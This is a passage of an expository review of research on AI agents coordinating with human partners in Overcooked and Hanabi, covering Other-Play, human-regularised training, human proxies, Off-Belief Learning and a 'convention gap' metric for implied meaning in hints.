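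This sharing lets the program respond faster when the partner's behavior changes. Suppose there are two types and $\eta=1$. For ten actions, the first type gives each action a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.2. Then the partner changes and the probabilities swap. Without sharing, the second type needs eleven actions to overtake the first, because it has to make up for all the earlier evidence. If the program shares 2% of the weight each time, the second type never falls far below 1% and overtakes the first after three actions.

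The researchers tested this by replacing the artificial partner with a different one halfway through a game. A version of TALENTS without sharing kept its first estimate of the partner and scored lower in the second half than the full version. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the same project, reports the same result.

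Both tests show that an agent can keep up when its partner changes. But the partner was replaced regardless of what the agent did, and the replacement did not adjust to the agent as a person might. People often change in response to their partner, and then fast adjustment can make things worse. In the salad example, the agent and the person keep missing each other because the agent always switches quickly to the person's last choice. Li and colleagues leave for future work the task of influencing the partner towards better strategies.

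In a study with 119 participants, people scored significantly higher when teamed with TALENTS than with GAMMA or an agent trained directly with a partner pool. Each person played only one four-minute game with each agent, so the study measured how well TALENTS works with a new partner, not how well they play together after several games. The study did not include the version without sharing, so it is unknown how much the ability to track changes contributed.

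### Whose learning raises the score

Studying how people adapt to an AI partner requires scores from many games with the same partner. The human study of CooT collected such scores: 36 people each played eight games in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring, in random order. The published results give only one average per agent, which was 63.5 for CooT, 53.0 for an agent trained with a maximum-entropy pool, 51.0 for a clone and 40.5 for a Hidden-Utility agent. Wang and colleagues recorded the games, so anyone with the recordings could plot the eight scores separately. A rise only with CooT would suggest that its memory helps, while a similar rise with all four agents would suggest that the people were adapting.

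Participants' comments suggest that some of the improvement came from the people. Nine people described CooT as adapting to them, more than for any other agent. But three said something similar about the clone, which had no memory. One wrote, "He acts stupid at first but learns very fast." Either this person had learned to work with the clone and credited it with the improvement, or a few good games came late by chance. Ratings of how adaptive an agent seems, including those in the NestRL study, are open to the same mistake.

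An agent that cannot learn is a useful control because it separates the person's learning from the agent's. *Adaptation and Transfer of Robot Motion Policies for Close Proximity Human-Robot Interaction* describes an experiment in which people worked with an adaptive robot and with one that always moved in a straight line to its goal. Half of them worked with the adaptive robot first, and half with the unchanging one first. Any improvement over time with the unchanging robot had to come from the person, but the control doesn't show whether the person got better at the task or got used to that robot.

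Research on human pairs suggests that familiarity with a partner matters in itself. *Partner familiarity enhances performance in a manual precision task* studied people who repeatedly did delicate work together while feeling each other's movements through a shared object, and suggests that they learn to predict their particular partner. *Becoming Team Members* adds that people learn to work together in two stages. In the first, they adjust to each other, often without noticing. In the second, they talk about what has changed and give each other feedback. Players in these Overcooked studies can't do that, so the results may underestimate how well people and AI systems adapt when they can talk.

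An experiment could separate all three sources of improvement by combining the unchanging agent with a change of partner. Some people would play ten games with an agent that remembers earlier games, and others would play ten with the same agent with its memory switched off. Everyone would then play several more games with a second agent of similar ability but different habits. If scores rose even without the agent's memory, the improvement came from the people, and the games with the second agent would show how much of it was skill at the game. If scores rose faster with the agent that remembers, the difference would show how much its own adaptation adds.

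## How self-trained Hanabi agents score with human players

Unlike the players in the Overcooked studies, Hanabi players can send each other messages, but only as short hints about cards. To do well, both players have to draw the same conclusions from a hint. Agents trained with the best self-play methods average about 24.6 of the 25 possible points with copies of themselves, but a leading self-play agent averaged about 9 with people.

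### Rules and private signals

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds one pile per colour, from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card on the piles. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they see their partner's cards but not their own.

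On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card without seeing it. A hint uses one of the team's eight hint tokens and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches a chosen colour or number. Discarding a card returns a token. A played card stays on its pile if it is the next one needed. Otherwise, the team loses one of its three lives. The game ends when the lives are gone, the piles are complete, or the deck has run out and everyone has had one last turn. Some studies give a team that loses all its lives zero points and others let it keep its score, so averages from different studies are often not comparable.

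Hint tokens are scarce, so agents gain by making a hint convey more than its literal content. Suppose that early in self-play an agent hints "blue" slightly more often when its partner's newest card is playable. The partner, a copy of the same agent, then scores slightly more often if it plays its newest card after a blue hint. Training reinforces both habits until "blue" means "play your newest card". In another training run, "red" might come to mean this instead. Hu and colleagues found one agent that hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card" and another that took the same hint to mean "play your second card". *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, reports that agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero together.

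### Removing arbitrary colour codes

Other-Play, the label-shuffling method that Hu and colleagues illustrated with levers in 2020, shuffles the colours in Hanabi. Swapping red and blue everywhere leaves the game unchanged, so nothing in the rules favours one colour for a particular signal. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right],$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling of the colours and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after relabelling. One player's blue may be the other's green, and the pairing changes from game to game, so a code based on blue stops working. A code that treats all colours alike can survive. One of the trained agents used any colour hint at all to mean "play your fifth card".

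The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, varying the random starting values and the network design. Some agents also had to predict whether each of their own cards was playable or safe to discard.

| Training method | Score with a copy | Score with other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
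| Other-Play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Hu and colleagues paired people with their best Other-Play agent and with a leading self-play agent from earlier work. The self-play agent scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting values. Losing only three points with unfamiliar partners made it look like a reasonable teammate.

Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, each played one game with a self-play agent and one with an Other-Play agent. They averaged 9.15 points with the self-play agent and 15.75 with the Other-Play agent. For each shuffled deck, one person played with one agent and a different person with the other. The Other-Play agent's team scored higher on 15 decks, lower on three and the same on two ($p=.004$).

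The averages overstate how well both agents did because teams kept their points after losing all their lives. This happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. If those games had counted as zero, the averages could not have exceeded 13.75 and 3.75, even with a perfect score in every other game.

The fall from 20.99 to 9.15 shows how little cross-play can reveal about play with people. Agents that differ only in their starting values share a network design, a learning method and an extra task, and probably many habits as a result. Hu and colleagues treat good cross-play as necessary for working with people. This result is compatible with that view, but it shows that good cross-play is not sufficient.

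### Equal scores and a clear preference

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) expected people to prefer the Other-Play agent and score higher with it than with SmartBot, a program of hand-written rules. Each of their 29 participants played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly ($p=.71$), although a study of this size could have missed a modest difference.

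People clearly preferred SmartBot, which they trusted more, found easier to understand and thought was the better player. The three participants who reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent all gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference rating. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

Participants' comments suggest that the Other-Play agent frustrated them by ignoring their hints. One said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." The 19 more experienced players rated the agent worse than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with an unpredictable partner. They add that human players, unlike the partners Other-Play assumes, often agree on conventions before a game and discuss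 it afterwards.

Scores were higher in the second set of three games than in the first ($p=.009$). The partner changed between sets and the order of partners varied, so players seem to have been learning the game and the interface rather than adapting to a particular agent. Scores also tended to rise within a set ($p=.06$), which either explanation could account for.

A later paper, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), supports the finding that score is a poor guide to preference. In its experiment with 241 people, the final score predicted people's preferences less well than other measures, including how varied an agent's actions were and how well it teamed with other AI agents.

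### An agent trained on human games

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, started from about 240,000 two-player games on the website BoardGameArena. They kept every game, good or bad, and the average score was 15.9. A clone fitted to these games predicted 64% of people's moves, but a clone tends to play like an average player at best. To imitate stronger players too, the researchers had a search program look ahead from each position and choose move $a$ with probability

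$$P(a)\propto \pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid\tau)\,\exp\left[\frac{Q(\tau,a)}{\lambda}\right].$$

$\tau$ is the game so far as the player has seen it, $Q$ is the search's estimate of the score after the move, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the program keeps to human play. Suppose the clone would give a hint 90% of the time and play a card 10% of the time, but the search's estimated score is one point higher for playing the card. The program then plays the card 11% of the time with $\lambda=10$ and 23% of the time with $\lambda=1$.

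The researchers generated 250,000 games at several values of $\lambda$ and used them to fit a new model that could imitate players of different strengths. They trained an agent to play with this model and to mildly favor moves people would make. During real games, the agent searched ahead to avoid serious mistakes. The researchers compared it with an agent trained to play with an ordinary clone of human players, as in the 2019 Overcooked study.

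In the first experiment, 56 people each played one game with an expert human, one with the clone-trained agent and one with the human-regularised agent, in random order. They did not know who their partner was. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

| Participants' own rating of their skill | With a human expert | With the clone-trained agent | With the human-regularised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
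| Newcomer (2 people) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Beginner (17) | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Expert (14) | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |
| Everyone (56) | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |

Both agents averaged higher scores than the human experts, mostly because of games with beginners and intermediate players. The human-regularised agent's overall lead was only about 1.4 standard errors, treating the averages as independent, so it could be chance. Still, the results are good evidence that a frozen model of human play can be an adequate training partner, because strangers scored about as well with an agent trained that way as with a person who had played for more than 500 hours.

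A good partner for one group of people can be a poor one for another. Experts did best with other experts, which Hu, Wu and colleagues attribute to the few well-known sets of conventions that experts share. Those conventions probably didn't help beginners, who averaged 9 points with an expert.

In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games in total. They averaged 22.2 points with the human-regularised agent and 21.2 with the clone-trained agent ($p=.097$), and had perfect scores in 32% and 23% of games, respectively ($p=.058$). These results hint that human-regularised training produces a better partner for experts, but do not establish it.

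The average with the clone-trained agent was also more than four points higher than experts had scored in single games. Experts may have adapted to this unchanging partner by learning its habits over repeated games. But the experts who played repeated games also knew which agent they were playing with and earned money for every point, and the researchers recruited them separately from the single-game group.

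### A public test with human proxies

Hu, Wu and colleagues could not collect enough games with people to test more agents or to test each part of their method separately. In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues set up the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge to make such comparisons easier to run and repeat. They trained four human proxies on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, an online Hanabi site. Other researchers register an agent and get one run of 1,000 games with the proxies at each team size. The proxies stay on a private server so that entrants cannot train agents with them, and only 3,079 of the recorded games are public.

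The researchers first fitted clones to the recordings, but the three-player clones lost all their lives in 66% and 76% of games with their own copies. They then improved the clones by human-regularised self-play, whose loss includes a penalty for departing from the clone:

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{play}}+\lambda\sum_a \pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid\tau)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid\tau)}{\pi_{\text{proxy}}(a\mid\tau)}.$$

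$L_{\text{play}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, which training lowers by favouring moves that lead to more points. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the proxy chooses each move as often as the clone does. The weight $\lambda$ was between 0.1 and 0.3 for the four proxies.

Suppose the clone gives a hint 80% of the time and discards 20% of the time. A proxy that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.19. One that hints only 1% of the time has a divergence of 3.19, so dropping a common human move raises the divergence a lot. Adding a new move raises it much less. If the clone always hints and the proxy instead plays a card 20% of the time, the divergence is 0.22.

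A separate experiment varied $\lambda$ while keeping the other settings the same. The clone it started from predicted 67% of human moves.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Human moves predicted | Perfect games out of 5,000 | Games scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 67% | 1,166 | 113 |

Without a penalty, the agent forgot much of what it had learned from people and rarely played a perfect game, while a very large penalty left it with some of the clone's fragility. A penalty weight of 0.2 avoided both problems and made prediction only slightly worse.

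### Checks on whether the proxies play like people

Dizdarević and colleagues tested the finished proxies on games they had not trained on. The two-player proxies predicted 63% of moves, and the three-player ones predicted 43% and 44%, up to eight points below their clones. The proxies also played well with the clones. A three-player clone averaged 7.2 points with copies of itself and 18.9 with two proxies as partners, so the self-play stage had not replaced the human conventions with private ones.

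The proxies also closely matched people on two measures of playing style. When a hint token was available, people in the two-player recordings gave a hint on 47% of turns, and the proxies did so on 45% and 48%. People and proxies also had about the same amount of information about the cards they played. But a proxy could match these averages even if it blended different people's styles, as the 2019 Overcooked clone did.

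The researchers also went through one game move by move and judged that the proxy followed human conventions in 88% of moves. They describe its mistakes as very human-like, and some were, such as applying the right convention in the wrong situation. However, three of the eight mistakes were the same player passing over the same playable blue 3 on successive turns, which seems less typical of someone who knows the conventions.

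### Scores with the proxies

The table shows the first results of the challenge. Agents marked "1,000 games" learned from a small sample of the recordings for each team size, to test how much a little human data helps. A lost game scores zero.

| Agent | Human data | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | None | 21.0 | – |
| Clone-trained agent | 1,000 games | 19.4 | 11.9 |
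| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Human-regularised agent | 1,000 games | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | Written description | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.4 | 14.4 |
| Clone | 1,000 games | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Clone-trained agent | All training games | 22.6 | 18.8 |
| Human proxies | All training games | 22.8 | 20.9 |

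The best two-player agent under the challenge's data limit used no human data and was trained with Off-Belief Learning, which discourages agents from reading private meanings into hints. This is strong evidence for synthetic training if the proxies are good substitutes for people. Large amounts of human data still helped the clone-trained agent, whose score rose from 19.4 to 22.6 when it used all the training games. However, the test favoured that agent because its training partner and the proxies learned from the same recordings.

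Fictitious Co-Play did much worse than its Overcooked results might suggest, even though it trained with 144 partners from 36 training runs. Hanabi allows so many conventions that a pool of this size may contain few that resemble human ones. The researchers trained only one Fictitious Co-Play agent, so better tuning might have helped. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, played only 100 games, so its scores are less precise.

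The challenge also tests how well agents predict people's moves, and the results differ sharply from the scores. Among the two-player agents limited to 1,000 human games, the clone predicted best and scored worst. The clone-trained agent came second on score but was among the worst at prediction, which suggests that an agent can score well with people without playing like them.

### Newer results and a different stand-in

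In November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues reported higher scores with the two-player proxies in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. They gave language models two hours to write a program that plays Hanabi and improve it by testing it with copies of itself. They then trained a neural network by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the program's moves. This resembles human-regularised training, but uses a program based on a written description of human conventions instead of a model fitted to recordings. The best version, which used a program written by GPT-6 Astra, scored 21.75 with the proxies. Off-Belief Learning scored 19.70 in the same study, slightly less than in the original challenge.

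The study also used the Will-Hanabi bot, which Hanabi players developed to follow the H-group conventions. The Off-Belief Learning agent scored 19.70 with the proxies but 5.19 with the bot, even though players on hanab.live use the same conventions and similar agents should therefore score well with both.

Giving the language models a description of the basic H-group conventions also had an uneven effect. With the bot, scores rose by 5 to 11 points for programs written by all four models. With the proxies, scores rose for two models and fell for two, none by more than 1.4 points. The proxies may cope better with partners who don't know the conventions, or they may rely on advanced conventions that the description left out. Either way, how ready an agent appears to be for human partners depends heavily on which substitute researchers choose.

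Chirra and colleagues tested no human players and warn against treating their results as evidence of effective coordination with people. Dizdarević and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the ultimate way to validate their proxies would be through games with people, but no such games appear to have been published since.

### Which people the proxies represent

All the recorded games follow the H-group conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that a player community publishes and teaches these conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that the conventions are a collection of techniques, which players combine differently according to their skill, so the recordings contain a variety of styles. This reasonably answers the objection that the proxies know only one strategy, but it doesn't address how agents would play with people who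 have never learned the conventions. The 2022 experiment suggests this could matter, because human experts were excellent partners for other experts but poor ones for beginners. A ranking based on the proxies may mostly show which agents suit trained players.

The recordings also seem to leave out the worst games. A team that loses all its lives scores zero, but the lowest score in the two-player games is 1, and the average is 23.1. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 for human pairs on the same site. Different scoring rules or periods may explain part of the gap. But if lost games are missing, the proxies had few examples of the misunderstandings that end a game early.

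The proxies' parameters also stay fixed. As Dizdarević and colleagues stress, a proxy can still respond to the history of the game, but its training did little to make it respond well to a partner who follows another convention. In the recordings, both players follow H-group conventions, and in self-play the proxy's partner is a copy of itself. A person who sees a partner ignore a hint might stop relying on that kind of hint, while a proxy may become less predictable in a situation it has rarely encountered. A proxy also cannot carry information from one game into the next, whereas the experts in 2022 could.

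Games with real players could test all of this. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one. Repeating this design with a proxy as a fourth partner would show whether people score as well with the proxy as with each other. Experienced hanab.live players and beginners could also each play ten games with several agents from the challenge. If the agents ranked differently with beginners, the proxies would be valid only for experienced players. If people's scores with the Off-Belief Learning agent rose steadily over the ten games, single games with a proxy would underestimate how well people can learn to work with that agent.

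## What Hanabi hints mean beyond their literal content

Two Hanabi players can score well by playing only cards they are sure of, or by taking risks that a shared convention makes safe. Their score doesn't show which they did, so Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, look at individual plays. They calculate how often the cards a player chose would fail if hints had only their literal meaning, then subtract how often those cards actually failed. The difference, in percentage points, is the convention gap.

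A "red" hint literally means that the cards it points out are red and the player's other cards are not. Anything more, such as "play this one now", is implied.

### Calculating the gap

The literal failure probability of a play, $\hat p_i$, is the chance that the card won't fit on its pile, given the hints so far and the cards the player can see. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the play fails and 0 if it succeeds. Over $N$ plays,

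$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i.$$

In the paper's example, hints have narrowed a card to red or blue, numbered 2 to 5. The red pile has reached 1 and the blue pile 3. The partner's hand and the discard pile together show one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3. The table lists what the card could still be.

| Possible card | Copies the player cannot see | Fits on its pile |
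|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3, red 4 or red 5 | 1 of each | No |
| Blue 2 or blue 5 | 1 of each | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |

Three of the eight unseen copies are playable, so a play based only on the hint's literal content would fail with probability 5/8, or 62.5%. If players made eight such plays and only one failed, their failure rate would be 12.5%, which is 50 percentage points lower.

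The player's other cards can change the calculation, although in this example they carry no information. If hints had shown that one of them was the unseen red 2, the played card could not be that copy, and the probability would rise to 5/7. Fukushima and colleagues therefore count every possible hand, not just the possible identities of one card.

### When the gap must be zero

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

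- The shuffle is fair.
- The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what the player then sees.
- The player acts only on what they have seen in the game.

A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour meets the condition on partners. The player learns which cards have that colour, but learns nothing from the partner's choice of hint. A partner who deliberately picks a playable card breaks the condition.

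The proof considers every deck order that fits what the player has seen. A fair shuffle makes these orders equally likely at the start. If the conditions on both players hold, the players would have been equally likely to make the same moves with any of these orders, so their moves don't make any order more likely than another. Counting the possibilities, as in the example, therefore gives the true chance of failure, and over many plays the actual failures match the predicted ones.

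The odds change when a partner chooses hints with a purpose. Suppose the partner is three times as likely to give a certain hint when the card is playable as when it isn't. Each of the three playable copies in the example then counts three times, and the chance of failure drops from 5/8 (62.5%) to 5/14 (about 36%). Literal counting therefore overestimates the chance of failure by about 27 points.

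The researchers checked the proof with simulated players that met all three conditions. Over 2.06 million plays, the gap was −0.01 points.

Players can have a positive gap without sharing a convention. In another simulation, one program hinted at playable cards and the other always played the newest card that the latest hint had pointed out. Their gap was +15.5, even though they had no agreement. A gap of zero can also mislead, because someone who plays only cards that are certain to fit never fails and never expects to, so their gap is zero whatever their partner's hints imply.

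### People and rule-based agents

The games between human pairs came from hanab.live, the online site that also supplied the games for the human proxies. In February 2026, Fukushima and colleagues took the latest 1,500 two-player games and removed unfinished games and plays by suspected bots, which left 425 games. The games between people and AI partners came from an older public collection of 2,035 games. The researchers ran their own simulations to produce the games between rule-based agents.

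| Players | Plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Pairs of rule-based agents | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The agents' gap is near zero largely because they rarely took risks. In 82% of their plays, the card was certain to fit. When the researchers counted only uncertain plays, the gap was +45.2 for human pairs, +25.2 for people with AI partners and −3.5 for the agents. The negative figure comes from one agent that will play a card with only a 25% chance of fitting. The other two agents that took risks had gaps close to zero.

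Most of the human pairs' gap came from cards that exactly one hint had pointed out, which made up 65% of their plays. The literal prediction was that 41.1% of these plays would fail, but only 5.5% did. H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, a guide to the conventions common on the site, explains how this is possible. Each hint normally concerns one particular card and means either "play it" or "save it", so a player who hears "blue" can play a blue card without knowing its number.

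The gap shows that the partner's choices carried extra information, but not that the player used it. The cards people passed over are better evidence of use. On the same turns, the card that looked safest from literal information would have failed 15.6% of the time, three times as often as the card people chose. People also weren't just following the latest hint, because the newest card it pointed out would have failed 26.7% of the time.

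These players are far from typical, because H-Group players agree on their published conventions before a game starts. The gap might be much smaller for friends who play occasionally. It's also impossible to tell from the logs whether some players chatted during the game or had seen the same deck before, and either could produce a gap unrelated to hints.

It is also unclear why people had a larger gap with each other than with AI partners. The two groups played on different sites and may have differed in skill. A larger gap also doesn't mean a better score. Counting lost games as zero, people with AI partners averaged 7.2 points, while the pairs of rule-based agents averaged 10.7.

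### Partners that choose hints by intent

The games with AI partners allow a fairer comparison because the program randomly picked one of three partners for each game. They come from *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*, in which Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba set out to build an agent that plays better with people.

The simplest partner, Outer, plays cards that are certain to be playable and gives hints that add new information. Intentional first chooses what the person should do with each card. It then predicts how the person would react to each possible hint and rejects hints that would prompt the wrong play or discard. Full chooses hints in the same way but also infers intent from the person's hints. If a hint points out a card that might be playable, Full plays it.

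| Partner | Predicted failures by people | Actual failures | Gap | Failures when people played right after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 30.8% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 8.3% |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 7.6% |

Judged only by the literal content of the hints, the cards people chose to play were about equally risky with all three partners, yet their plays failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand than the other partners' hints did, but fewer for the hinted cards.

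Two participants supplied 53% of these human plays, and half the participants played at most two games. The result still holds without those two participants, with gaps of +6.3, +21.2 and +23.8. All 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full.

This doesn't show that people understood the partners' intentions. About 58% of the cards hinted by Full and Intentional were playable at the time, compared with 44% for Outer, so playing a hinted card would have worked more often with Full and Intentional. With Full, always playing the newest card from the latest hint would have failed on 17.2% of the same turns, not much more than the 14.4% for people's own choices. In human pairs, that rule did far worse than the players, which suggests that human pairs used richer conventions.

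Only Full could benefit much from implied meaning in the person's hints. Its own plays had a gap of +16.9. Outer and Intentional almost never played an uncertain card, so a person who hinted "blue" to mean "play this" would usually have had to give another hint about the number. According to NC State, where the researchers worked, the 224 people in the original tests found Full more fun to play with and more intentional in its play than the other programs.

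Language models can be just as cautious. Fukushima and colleagues paired several with a re-creation of Full in shortened games. For GPT-5.4, since superseded, 96% of the cards it played were certain to fit. It took too few risks to show whether it understood what Full's hints implied.

### Learning to read intent in steps

Full's way of interpreting hints was written by hand. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, developed a way for agents to learn such interpretations without human data and without inventing a private code. The agent chooses each move as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had made all the past moves, while expecting its own new policy $\pi_1$ to make all the future ones. The value it learns for a situation is

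$$V^{\pi_0\rightarrow\pi_1}(\tau^i)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\left[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\right].$$

Here $\tau^i$ is what player $i$ has seen so far. $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)$ gives the probabilities of the hidden cards, assuming $\pi_0$ made the past moves, and $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is the expected score from that point if everyone follows $\pi_1$. In practice, the program samples a hand for the agent from these probabilities and calculates how well the move would do with it.

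At level 1, $\pi_0$ acts at random. A "green" hint from a random player reveals essentially nothing except that a card is green, so the hint cannot come to mean "play your newest card". The agent still learns to give useful hints because it expects its partner to act sensibly on them.

Another version of the cat-or-dog guessing game shows why past and future moves require different assumptions. Alice sees the animal, and the pair gains 10 points if Bob names it correctly and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a lamp, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point.

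Self-play agents invent a code using the lamp, which earns 10 points with some partners and loses 10 with others. An agent trained with a random partner ends the game, because that partner would not make use of anything it was shown. The level 1 agent gives up points to remove the barrier blocking its partner's view, and earns 5 points with any partner trained the same way.

At level 2, the agent treats past moves as if a level 1 agent had made them. Level 1 agents tend to hint at useful cards, so the level 2 agent takes a hint as evidence that the hinted card is useful. Each further level builds on the one below. For a given starting policy, the method has only one solution, so separate training runs should produce compatible agents. In Hanabi, level 4 agents averaged 24.10 points with copies of themselves and 23.76 with agents from other runs.

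The table shows the scores that Hu and colleagues reported for agents paired with a clone of human play, and the gaps that Fukushima and colleagues measured when one agent from each level played with a copy of itself. Hu and colleagues' 2021 paper did not report on level 5.

| Level | Score with the human clone | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
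| 2 | 16.0 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 16.8 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | – | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Level 5's plays looked three times as risky as level 1's but failed less than half as often. Synthetic agents can therefore convey much implied meaning without learning from people. Level 1's gap is probably above zero because its partner, a copy of itself, also prefers useful hints to random ones.

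Implied meaning helps only if the partner shares it. An Other-Play agent scored about as well with copies of itself as level 4 did, but scored only 8.6 points with the clone. The Off-Belief Learning agents improved with the clone mostly between levels 1 and 2. From level 2 to level 4, the gap grew by another 7.5 points, but the score with the clone rose by only 0.7. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture the conventions people can also introduce during a game.

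### Where people and agents differ

Fukushima and Puphal's *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (October 2026) compared the human pairs with the five levels in different situations. The most common convention was to immediately play a card whose colour a partner had just named, and the gap there was nearly the same for people (+40.9) and level 5 (+40.3). That situation accounts for three quarters of level 5's total gap.

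The same habit hurts level 5 when its partner is a level 1 agent. In that pairing, 13.3% of the cards it played right after a colour hint failed, compared with about 1% when it played with a copy of itself. The pair averaged 19.3 points, below the 21.1 that two level 1 agents averaged together. Level 5 may make the same mistake with a person who names colours only to share information.

People and agents differed most when a hint pointed out one card and the player played another. After colour hints of this kind, the gap was +61.3 for people and +13.7 for level 5. People also made such plays about nine times as often. Most of these plays fit a convention called the finesse, in which a player hints at one card to ask their partner to play another, in a position set by the convention. For example, a hint might point out a 2 that can't be played because its 1 is missing. If the hint is worth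 giving now, the partner probably holds the missing 1 and should play the card in the agreed position.

In the clearest cases, people played a card that no hint had pointed out, right after a colour hint about another card. Based on literal information alone, 69.6% of these 193 plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. Off-Belief Learning may have trouble discovering this convention because each level interprets hints using the policy of the level below. If lower levels never use a hint to point to a different card, higher levels have no such use to learn from. Fukushima and Puphal offer this as one interpretation and have not tested it.

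People also used conventions earlier in the game than level 5 did. In the first five turns, their gap was +18.3 and level 5's was +6.8, while in the middle of the game the two gaps were close. That fits players who already know a system when they start. Even pairs who met only once in the sample, and whose players each appeared in at most two games, had a gap of +22.1. The sample covers nine days, though, so some of these pairs may have known each other.

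The overall pattern also appeared in 1,858 public games from the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge. The human gap there was +27.6, and its size in different situations closely matched the first sample ($r=0.97$). These games come from the same site as the first sample and exclude the worst games, so they confirm the pattern only for this community.

A team may not need a convention even if its gap is large. When the researchers stopped level 5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell by 2 points, from 24.1 to 22.1. The agents played many of the same cards a turn later. Forbidding them to play any card they knew only by colour lowered the average score by 5.8 points.

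### What a clone of human play keeps

Fukushima and Puphal also fitted a behavioural clone to 1,700 of the challenge's public games. The clone lost every game with a copy of itself, so they tested it with a level 5 partner. It kept the common convention of playing a newly drawn card straight after a colour hint, with a gap of +59.9. But when it played a card other than the one a colour hint had pointed out, its gap was −5.7, compared with +61.3 for people.

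The researchers conclude that cloning preserves frequent conventions and loses rare human ones. Lack of data is a plausible cause, because clones of level 5 resembled the original more closely as the number of games grew from 1,858 to 20,000. The choice of partner may also be a cause, because level 5 rarely uses the finesse, and even an expert who expected it could misread level 5's hints and play the wrong card. A clone of level 5 did better than the human clone with the same partner, but it had never learned to expect the finesse.

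A fairer test would take positions from human games the clone had not trained on, just after one player signals a finesse, and check whether the clone picks the right card. The test should also cover the challenge's human proxies, which Fukushima and Puphal did not test. The proxies learned from far more games and then improved through self-play, so they may have kept the finesse.

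## Reaction time, inconsistency and fatigue

A delay of a fifth of a second can cause a crash in a real-time game, whereas a Hanabi player can take an extra second to interpret a hint without losing anything. Researchers have built realistic delays into synthetic partners and modelled human slips and habits, but they have rarely simulated fatigue.

### Two pilots in one lunar lander

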